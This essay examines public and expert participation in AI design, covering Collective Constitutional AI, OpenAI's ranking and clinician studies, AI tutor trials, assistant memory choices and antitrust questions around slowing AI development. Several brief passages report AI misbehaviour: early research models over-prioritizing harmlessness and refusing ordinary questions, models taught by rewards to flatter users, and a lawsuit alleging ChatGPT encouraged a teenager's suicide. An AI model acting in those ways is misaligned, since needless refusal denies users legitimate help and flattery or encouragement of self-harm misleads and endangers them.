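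Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, conclude that people affected by a foundation model (a general-purpose model) cannot meaningfully shape it as a whole, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". In older uses of machine learning, they argue, the task and the likely users are known in advance, so participants can help define the problem, collect the data and design tests that resemble real use. When a model is meant for an unlimited number of tasks, it is hard to say even which training data is harmful, since that depends on the use. The large companies that build the models also have no particular obligation to any one community.

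They tested this against existing practice with four questions taken from earlier work on participation in AI: why participants are needed, what they can influence, who takes part, and in what form. The answers range from consultation, the weakest level of participation, through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, where participants shape the whole process. Most post-training with human feedback ranked lowest. Contract workers compare pairs of answers using criteria set by the developer, who then uses their judgements to adjust an existing model. Projects in which members of the public vote on rules for a model ranked slightly higher, because participants could propose their own rules. Still, they had no guarantee that their votes would affect the model and no say in whether the company should build it.

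Suresh and colleagues therefore want to move participation closer to where people use a model. Borrowing terms from carpentry, they propose a "subfloor" on top of the foundation model, which is a set of shared tools, norms and rules for one field, such as reproductive health. Above it is the "surface", an individual product such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. At the subfloor it becomes clear whom to invite, and one clinic can reuse what patients and nurses worked out for another. The paper develops the idea for clinical care, financial services and journalism.

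This is good advice about whom to invite, though the ceiling on what participation can achieve is probably lower for Suresh and colleagues' purposes than for CTA. They want participation to shift power to people who have little of it, while Schot asked whether the design changes, which is easier to achieve. Meeting the designers gave Dutch car dismantlers no more power over carmakers, but it helped solve the recycling problem.

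Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a model adapted to one task inherits the faults of the original. If the developer's rewards have taught a model to agree with people, patients and nurses at a clinic that uses it can ask for instructions that discourage this, but the tendency stays in the weights and may come back in a long conversation. Only the AI developer can properly deal with traits that a model carries into every product, such as flattery or skill at hacking. The people who work in a particular setting should decide the questions specific to it.

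### Two AI tutors

Teaching is one of the few settings where researchers have run large randomised trials of AI products, and two trials reported in 2026 had rather different results.

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students from 48 classes in twelve junior secondary schools. Teachers in half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that asks questions more often than it gives answers, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had students work in pairs sharing one device, led a discussion and summed up. Test scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong gained most, although the researchers wanted weaker students to gain most.

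*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some were randomly assigned to use Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo is an AI tutor that the education charity Khan Academy added to its online exercises, and it coaches students instead of giving them answers. These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but they asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that many sent off-topic messages or tried to get the tutor to reveal the answer.

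The setting probably explains a good deal of the difference in results, but the trials also differed in product, length and how they measured success. The Sierra Leone estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval begins at 0.027, so the real effect could be as small as the one in Tennessee.

The trials do show that people who had studied only the model could not have foreseen its effect on education. In Sierra Leone, much of the design was in the lesson, and Google and Fab AI consider the teachers as essential as the software. No choice in pretraining or in a behaviour specification could have provided those teachers. This is a problem for both premises, because choices that schools make after release seem to matter at least as much as many that developers make before it.

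Product design still makes some difference. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers about AI in schools, only 20 of which had strong causal evidence. They found more promise in tools that lead students through the steps than in general-purpose assistants. Khanmigo was a tool of this kind, but its script was written for students who wanted to understand their mistakes, and many of the students who used it wanted to finish the exercise.

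Teachers could have warned the designers how much motivation matters. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that the trial had shown this and that it would not surprise educators. A discussion with teachers before release could therefore have been useful, although nobody would have guessed the figures. It would have been better to also include some of the twelve-year-olds who try to get the AI to give them the answer.

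### A worked example: memory across conversations

Assistants such as ChatGPT can remember what a user told them in earlier conversations. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Memory is a harder case for constructive technology assessment than an AI tutor, because it is not tied to a particular setting and affects nearly everyone who uses the assistant.

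The feature uses software on the company's servers to store notes or whole conversations, select what looks relevant when the user writes again, and give it to the model together with the new message. It does not change the model's weights.

The designers of an assistant's memory feature had to assume that each account belongs to one person, who wants the assistant to know them, roughly remembers what they have told it, and has not changed much since. These assumptions hold for many users, and some benefit a lot, such as a patient with a long illness who is tired of explaining it from the beginning. But if a couple shares a tablet, a wife who asks for a recipe may learn that her husband has been asking about divorce. A girl who has recovered from an eating disorder may find that the assistant still steers every conversation about food towards the disorder. Some people start a new conversation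 because they want an opinion from something that has not heard their side of the story, and memory interferes with this use, which the designers may never have considered.

An organiser could use these cases to decide whom to invite. The group might include a couple who share a tablet, a long-term patient, a teenager, a psychiatric nurse, and an adviser who helps people with controlling partners. They would not need to predict much, because controlling partners already search phones and patients already have to repeat themselves. They would meet both the engineers who build the feature and the researchers who train the model to use it, since the two groups make different decisions.

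| Choice | Main options | When it closes |
|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Short notes, or every conversation | The company can easily keep more later, but keeping less means deleting things on which users rely |
| How to divide it | One store for each account, or separate stores for people and projects | Largely at launch, because software cannot reliably sort a mixed store afterwards |
| Where to keep it | On the user's device, or on the company's servers | Largely at launch, because moving it means rebuilding the feature |
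| When to bring it up | Whenever it seems relevant, or only when the user asks | At each round of post-training, after which it opens again |
| Whether it starts switched on | On for everyone, or off until the user chooses it | Never in a technical sense, but within months in practice |
| Whether to train new models on it | Yes, no, or only with the user's consent | When the next training run begins |

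Going by the third column, the meetings should first cover how to divide the store and where to keep it. The adviser would have a strong opinion on both, though they sound like matters for engineers. If the assistant keeps one store for each account, a controlling partner who knows the password can ask the assistant what the other person has been worrying about. If the company holds everything on its servers, a court in a custody dispute may be able to order it to hand over the conversations.

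The next choice, training on people's remembered conversations, is the only one in the table that nobody can properly undo, because deleting the conversations does not remove what the model learned from them. Discussion of this choice therefore has to happen before the next training run, and users have no way of knowing when that will be.

The participants could wait until people have used the feature for a while before deciding when the assistant should mention what it remembers. Predictions would help little with this decision, and the developer can adjust the behaviour with each update. The girl with the eating disorder might want the assistant to drop the subject, while the nurse might want it to stay alert, but neither could say in advance how often it would get this wrong.

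Choosing whether memory should be on by default is hard, even though a company can switch it off for everyone in a minute. Collingridge's advice would be to launch with it off, watch the people who turn it on, and extend it if all goes well. But most people never change a setting, so a forgetful or exhausted patient, who might benefit most, may never discover the feature. If the company launches with memory on, it will soon have millions of users who would be angry to lose it, as subscribers were when they lost GPT-4o. A workshop could at least make the company consider both problems before choosing. Alternatively, the assistant could ask each person the first time remembering something would help. Engineers could build this without much trouble, and it requires no prediction.

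People whom users mention to an assistant are absent from this meeting and have no settings to change. When a user describes a friend's illness, the assistant may store information about the friend, even if the friend has never opened the application. An organiser cannot invite everyone whom users talk about, but almost every participant will have been the subject of gossip and can be asked to speak from that experience. Participants might ask that the assistant keep no notes on the health of anyone except the user. The developer would then have to make an exception for parents who use it to keep track of a sick child's medicines.

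## Public and expert input into AI design so far

AI developers have probably never held a meeting like the one imagined above for the memory feature, which brought together engineers, a psychiatric nurse and a couple who share a tablet. But they have asked members of the public to vote on rules, paid clinicians to mark a model's answers, and sought advice from philosophers and religious thinkers. Researchers outside the companies have run exercises that resemble Dutch CTA much more closely, but these researchers have no say over any model.

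### Rules for a chatbot, put to a vote

The best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer technology. It used Anthropic's existing training method, in which staff write a list of principles, called a constitution, in plain English. A model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones picked. Because the principles are in plain English, CIP saw a chance for people without technical training to steer a model directly.

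Before the exercise described in its blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's employees had chosen the model's principles themselves, with some help from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that this gave it an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), the research paper that followed, describes the procedure. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read or talked about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements,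 seven of which came from principles in Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP removed duplicates, nonsense and insults. It also removed statements it thought irrelevant or technically impossible, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity and a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using it. This left 275 statements.

To choose among the statements, the researchers had software sort the voters into two groups by voting pattern. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.45. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, to match the 95 in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723. Since neither share can exceed 1, every statement above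 the cut-off had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes this as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. The method's weakness is instead that it drops whatever the two groups disagree about. One participant wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, another wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare, and the researchers left out both statements. But a chatbot still has to respond when a user asks whether the state should require vaccination. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between the public's principles.

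### What the vote changed

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

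The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Another test asks questions about situations described too vaguely to give an answer, and counts how often a model falls back on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias on this test in all nine categories, with some of the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and Anthropic's slightly more harmless, though the difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant.

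Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political opinion surveys, the public's model refused more often, so its answers resembled those of American voters slightly less than the other model's did, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. This makes sense, because the public had asked for impartiality.

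None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. In its own tests, the models followed prohibitions better than positive instructions. This is a problem for the public's constitution, because more than half of it consists of positive instructions.

Participants also had no influence over other choices that shape a model, such as the weighting of training data and the selection of training prompts. Anthropic's first versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful replies. Staff traced this to the training data, which contained so many examples about avoiding harm that the models learned to prioritize harmlessness far above helpfulness. They fixed it by giving those examples less weight, and said the weighting mattered much more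 than they had expected. Staff also used the same training prompts for both models, which they later called a probable mistake because some of the public's principles had no bearing on those prompts.

One principle from the public reached customers. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a report from March 2024, the company added an instruction for Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and found that this reduced stereotyping. The result is small, but it resembles what happened when the Dutch protein developers heard that taste mattered. Anthropic had given accessibility too little attention, though it had nothing against it. About half of the public's ideas had no counterpart in Anthropic's constitution, but the company reported adopting only this one.

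The designers were much closer to this exercise than the traffic engineers were to the Groningen workshops, since the people who trained the models belonged to the research team. But they never talked with the voters, so the two groups could not ask each other why a statement was technically impossible or what somebody had meant by "unbiased".

### OpenAI's grants and rankings

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, and said the results would not bind the company for the time being. The teams included Rappler, a Philippine news site, and a project linked to vTaiwan, which had used online deliberation to advise Taiwan's government. In January 2024 OpenAI formed a team to work on building public input into its models.

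In June 2023 OpenAI also ran a pilot with CIP, in which Americans ranked the risks of AI that concerned them most. CIP explained in OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the list would inform the tests a model undergoes and the criteria for releasing it. This was more ambitious than a vote on how a chatbot should behave, because it concerned release. Neither organisation has pointed to a release criterion that changed as a result.

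*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposed that members of the public say what they want a model to achieve and that experts work out rules to achieve it. The researchers tried this on conversations about mental health, where most people know what they would want for a friend in trouble but not which words would help.

By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people on its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but were not asked to read the Spec. Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to twenty prompts and gave reasons for the rankings. OpenAI had chosen prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

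OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI conceded that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so the 80% may partly reflect its ability to predict what people like rather than how well the Spec fits their views.

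The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' comments and drafted the changes. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent. But the second method would not work with a million participants, because a researcher could not read all their comments.

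Every proposal then went through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. It warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Spec, which are the company's own. Its reviewers' argument for overruling participants was that someone ranking four answers to a single request for political material is not thinking about what happens when millions of people make such requests and a campaign uses the results to target individual voters.

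This is a good argument, but OpenAI could have put it to the participants. Most of them could have understood it quickly, and some might have changed their ranking. Others might have replied that the company could watch for mass campaigns without refusing an individual's request. That exchange would have been the central part of a CTA workshop. Here, the people with the wider view discussed the argument among themselves after the participants' involvement had ended. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledged that it might have misread them.

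The study led to changes in a document, but OpenAI did not report how much a model's behavior changed after training on the new wording. The study's effect on users is therefore harder to judge than that of Anthropic's smaller change.

### Clinicians, and a council on well-being

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They wrote examples of good answers, helped define bad ones and rated the model's answers. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 answers to serious cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings.

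This was closer to the protein project than either public vote was, because outsiders with relevant experience worked on a design that its makers could still change. OpenAI also added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests it runs on future models before release. But OpenAI had chosen the subject, and it badly needed the help. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The clinicians' task was to make the chatbot respond better to people in distress. At least as part of this work, they could not address whether a company should design a product that lonely people will confide in for hours.

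In the same month OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members mostly study psychology, child development or how people use technology. Some of them had already advised on its parental controls, including how to word the notice parents receive when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI said that it would remain responsible for its decisions. The same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, though the company later postponed this while it worked on estimating users' ages. Council members might well have had views on the plan, but an advisory body learns of such plans when the company chooses to tell it.

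### Experts behind Anthropic's 2026 constitution

When Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document in January 2026, it did not repeat the public vote. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from "various external experts" and comments from earlier versions of Claude, and that it hoped to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The document, *Claude's Constitution*, credits contributors "at Anthropic and beyond". These sources do not identify the outside experts or describe what they changed.

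The consultation continued after publication. In *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, Ramesh (2026) reported in October that the company was talking to religious and philosophical thinkers about morality, how its models behave and whether an AI could be conscious. These thinkers are well placed to start second-order learning because they have little reason to accept a software company's usual assumptions. They may also have had better access to the designers than the voters of 2023, since it is easier to argue over a draft with its writers than through a website.

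The experts' influence is harder to judge than the public's. After the 2023 vote, Anthropic published the statements, the anonymised votes, the code and a list of its own doubtful decisions, so anyone could trace how a participant's sentence became a principle or was dropped. No comparable record exists for the experts consulted on the new constitution, although that document matters more, since Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic published the full text, so outsiders can criticise it, but usually only after the model has learned from it.

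Anthropic also consulted its own customers on a much larger scale, asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI (*Public Benefit Report*, 2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. One worker in Colombia, for example, had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. These answers could help a company decide what to build, but they are too general to settle any particular design choice, and people who already use Claude are unlikely to object to it.

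### Exercises outside the companies

Researchers who do not work for a developer can ask about anything they like. Kieslich and two colleagues asked people in EU countries to write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 current or former professional writers, and 52 IT workers. Each participant read about the technology and then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters. The researchers discarded 20 stories as off-topic and 17 because a chatbot had probably helped write them, leaving 119.

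Nearly all the stories involved the quality of journalism, and many in every group described job losses and fake news. It was mainly news consumers who raised harm to people's mental health or reputation, while technology workers raised hacking. This supports the case for broadening participation, since a panel drawn from any one group would have missed some of these concerns. But the technology workers were recruited through a survey platform, and nothing suggests that they had built the models. None of the participants' stories could change a design.

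Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, concluded from this line of work that whoever conducts an assessment decides which effects count, and that companies prefer effects they can express as numbers. They argued that such exercises will therefore stay small if they depend on companies' goodwill, so policymakers would have to require them.

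*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes one-day dialogues with 284 lay people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Participants read material beforehand and tried the tools on the day. Small groups then discussed either generative AI or software that analyses faces. Each group picked a question, such as what would happen if public services relied on generative AI, and mapped the direct and indirect consequences. The group voted on which mattered most, listed who could act, and worked backwards from a future it wanted to the steps that would lead there.

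The organisers chose three topics for each technology, but participants could decide that the technology had no place in a desirable future. Almost everyone in the groups on generative AI accepted it under certain conditions, as did 75% to 100% of those who discussed facial software, depending on the country. More than nine in ten wanted legally binding rules. The results were meant for policymakers, and the method gave developers no part in the discussions, so by Schot's standard this was participatory TA.

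Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers from the past decade that used stories about the future, 21 of them mainly about AI. They sorted the papers by the same four levels of participation that Suresh and colleagues used. In 21 papers, participants only gave feedback on what researchers had written. In 13 they could alter it, in 17 they helped to create it, and in 5 they were in charge. The remaining three involved only the researchers. Barnett and colleagues found that papers meant to empower marginalised groups tended to give participants more control than papers meant to collect people's needs and values.

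The review cannot show how often such stories change a product, because it excluded papers that aimed to improve a particular design by asking its likely users. Barnett and colleagues dropped seven papers for this reason at the last stage of selection.

### Guidance ethics

Hardly anyone seems to have applied CTA, under that name, to a general-purpose model. Its closest Dutch descendant in practical use is the guidance ethics approach. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, a proponent of ethical CTA, developed it with Daniel Tijink of ECP, a Dutch platform on the information society. They published it in 2020 as a method for organisations that want to introduce a digital technology, including AI.

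A guidance ethics session takes about an afternoon and has three stages. Participants first look closely at one technology in one setting. They then list the people it affects, the effects it could have and the values at stake. Finally, they propose actions that may concern the technology, its surroundings or its users.

Suppose a hospital wants software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors, patients and the hospital's privacy officer might meet with the supplier and ask it to delete each recording once the doctor has approved the note. They might also ask the hospital to let patients read the notes before going home, and want doctors to practise spotting mistakes in drafts that look finished. This meeting would satisfy many of the conditions for CTA because the users are easy to find, the supplier is present, and some of the requests would change the design.

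The approach has two limits here. Verbeek and Tijink deliberately ask how to guide a technology instead of whether it is acceptable, so a patient who wants no machine listening at all may feel that her objection was dismissed before the meeting began. The supplier has also probably built its product on another company's general-purpose model, and that company, which could train away the model's faults, is not at the meeting.

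### How the exercises compare

Schot's criteria separate these exercises quite sharply.

| Exercise | Looking ahead | Treating technical and social design as one | What the developer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Little, since voters saw no examples of how a model would apply a rule | Partly, among the staff | First-order: it had neglected accessibility |
| OpenAI's ranking study | Little by participants, more by internal reviewers | Among reviewers only | First-order: where the Spec was unclear or unpopular |
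| OpenAI's clinicians | Some, from experience of known warning signs | Yes, within one subject | First-order: how to answer people in distress |
| Experts on Anthropic's constitution | Unknown | Probably, since the text is used in training | Possibly second-order, but with no public record |
| News stories in the EU | A great deal | In the stories, without the designers | Nothing directly |
| Dialogues in six countries | A great deal | In the discussions, without the designers | Nothing directly |
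| Guidance ethics | Some, for one setting | Yes, if the supplier attends | First-order for the supplier, nothing for the maker of the model |

Participants looked furthest ahead, and were freest to question the technology, in the exercises that no developer attended. When developers did learn something, they learned how to carry out their existing plans better. This is because an exercise is easier to connect to training if it produces rankings or short rules, and people who are ranking answers have no occasion to ask what the product is for.

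OpenAI and Anthropic both recognised part of this problem. Huang and colleagues thought participants should see examples of a model's behaviour and discuss statements with each other before voting. OpenAI wanted to give people more context and time. Either change would bring the exercises closer to van Merkerk's mixed workshops.

Getting designers to attend would not be enough. Rattay (2024), in *You are doing it wrong*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, followed a technical team as it brought ethics toolkits into its daily work. She describes the effect on developers as moral stress, a concept taken partly from nursing research, and argues that anyone trying to make technical work more ethical has to plan for it. Engineers who learn in a workshop that a feature endangers some users, but have no authority to change it, become more reflexive and may feel worse. So an organization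 that sends engineers to such a meeting should also send somebody who can approve a change.

### Questions that participants could not raise

In each exercise that a company ran, the company set the question. Anthropic asked for help to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot". OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. This is normal in survey research, and participants do struggle when given a blank page, as Anthropic found in its trials. But it left participants with no way to object that the company was asking about the wrong thing. The environmental groups in the German weedkiller assessment could at least demand a comparison with other methods and leave when the organisers refused. If someone recruited by a survey company to cast thirty votes made a similar demand or left, it would have no effect.

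The public votes did not cover whether to build a more capable model, how large to make it, what data to use, when to release it, what to charge for it or whether to publish the weights. Several of these choices are among the hardest to undo. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not dealt with organisational and governance decisions, and worried that their method might distract attention from those decisions.

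There are practical reasons, besides self-interest, why the public has had more say over chatbots' answers than over training runs. A thousand people can each judge a chatbot's answer in a minute, but decisions about a training run involve secrets, large sums and technical trade-offs that take days to explain. The Colmar committee shows that lay people can handle such material, but it had seven years and a patient coordinator.

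The public record contains no clear case in which Anthropic or OpenAI gave up a plan because participants objected. The disability principle is the nearest example of an exercise making a developer do something it had not already wanted to do. Anthropic had not thought of the principle, but it had no reason to resist it and gave up nothing by accepting it. OpenAI wanted better answers for people in crisis before it hired the clinicians. It accepted some of the public's changes to the Spec and kept the right to refuse the rest. INRA, by comparison, limited its own options with its promise about commercial vines.

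### Participation for show

In 2020 the sociologist Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned developers of machine learning against "participation-washing", or consultation that makes a company look open without giving anyone influence. In 2023 Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed twelve industry practitioners and specialists about participation in AI development. Interviewees mostly believed in participation, but it was expensive and depended on scattered individuals, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. The researchers concluded that companies' efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect.

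Anthropic sought public input because it expected questions about the democratic legitimacy of AI to become more prominent and wanted to learn how to answer them. OpenAI wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and later described public input as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. Surveys can also help a company find unpopular rules before newspapers report on them.

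A binding vote may not have been better, either. The participants in Anthropic's exercise were Americans who already knew something about chatbots, but Claude has users all over the world. A user in Lagos has as much reason to object to rules made by a thousand Americans as to rules made by Anthropic's staff. Huang and colleagues knew this and did not claim that their sample expressed the will of even the American public. A company can reasonably treat such a study as advice, as long as it does not present the study as more than that.

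Anthropic's blog post said that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior" of a language model. This was true of a small research model, but the model that customers received some months later had one new principle, and a casual reader of the post would probably have imagined more public influence. The same post listed the researchers' mistakes and judgement calls at length, which suggests they wanted more than publicity. The charge of showmanship therefore seems unfair to the researchers and more accurate about the companies, which have praised these experiments for three years without letting any of them settle anything important.

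OpenAI's published account of which proposals it accepted and which it rejected is the closest equivalent to the written reply that INRA promised its panel. The company could easily improve on this by sending the account to the thousand people who ranked the answers and asking whether it had understood their views.

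## Access and bargaining power when developers are few and secretive

OpenAI was free to ignore the thousand people who ranked its answers. Outsiders sometimes had a stronger position in the Netherlands, where NanoNed, the nanotechnology programme behind the lab-on-a-chip trial, funded its own assessors from the start. Van Merkerk describes NanoNed as a consortium of eight leading Dutch research institutes, with technology assessment as "an integral part of the programme". According to ScienceBlog (2005), the partners, including the electronics company Philips, planned about 200 projects and more than 1,200 person-years of work over five years, and reserved part of the budget for social scientists.

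The Dutch nanotechnology consortium funded technology assessment voluntarily. In 2002 its acting director, David Reinhoudt, noticed that American nanotechnology programmes were paying for research on social questions. He asked Arie Rip to spend a million euros on the same kind of research, and a proposal of a few pages was enough. Government agencies and reviewers thought the assessment programme very important, which helped the consortium justify its public funding. The successor programme, NanoNextNL, also included assessment. The University of Twente put the whole programme's cost at 250 million euros, half of it from the Dutch government.

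A NanoNed scientist could refuse to talk to an analyst, but both worked for the same programme, and its funders expected the analyst to be there. The leading AI companies train their models with money from investors and customers, who seldom expect analysts to be involved. This makes two of the five premises for applying CTA to AI harder to meet: that outsiders can get enough access to take part, and that developers have reason to act on the results.

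Private ownership does not rule out CTA, since Unilever and Gist Brocades both joined the protein project. Some AI development is also public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A funder could already write CTA into such a programme, much as Reinhoudt did. But far fewer people use the Swiss model than ChatGPT, and the companies behind the most popular models are harder to reach.

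### Few developers and close followers

There are few of these companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index, the latest of several changes of leader. An organiser who persuaded three or four companies to take part could influence models that hundreds of millions of people use, a far wider reach than any Dutch exercise had.

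But each refusal also does more harm to the research. If a chip scientist had turned van Merkerk down, he could have invited one from another university, but a study of how Google trains Gemini can't replace Google with another company. Outsiders who want access therefore depend on the goodwill of a few executives, who can choose the critics they prefer. In the week that Anthropic took the lead, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to users it had vetted. That is a sensible precaution for a hacking tool, but a company could vet people who want to study its plans the same way.

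Customers also have fewer designs to compare. Danish farmers could look up which make of wind turbine broke down most often and buy another. A school that dislikes how one AI assistant treats children has only a handful of others to choose from, and their makers tend to copy each other's features.

The leading companies are less of a bottleneck than this suggests, because other companies release similar models some months later. For each of the best models with downloadable weights, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best of these open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases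 a better open model. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both estimates may understate the lag because, as Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

A lag of a few months means that outsiders do not always need permission. A group of hospitals could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, invite patients and nurses, and decide together how to train it further for their wards. The hospitals would control the post-training and the product, and no company could end the exercise. They would still have to accept Moonshot's data and pretraining choices, and could not learn much about them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

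Followers weaken the fifth premise, however. A company that consults people for months may see rivals release a similar feature without consulting anybody. A leader has less time than the three-month figure suggests, because its closed rivals are usually closer behind than the open ones. But most of what a CTA group would ask for, such as separate memory stores for two people who share a tablet, would delay one feature and not the whole model, and few customers would leave over that.

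### What antitrust law allows

If no company wants to be the only one that slows down to listen, they could all do it together, but antitrust law makes this difficult in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. He suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day.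 Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to the agreement, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

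This follows the usual distinction in American law, where the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may usually decide for itself how fast to work. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied in effect that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is harmful. The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement existed, and a few approving posts on social media may not amount to one.

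Another case shows why a supporter of CTA might want this law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution-control devices. The companies settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, their cooperation kept cleaner cars off the road, and any joint promise by AI companies to move carefully could hide something similar. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous. But a leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down, and Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

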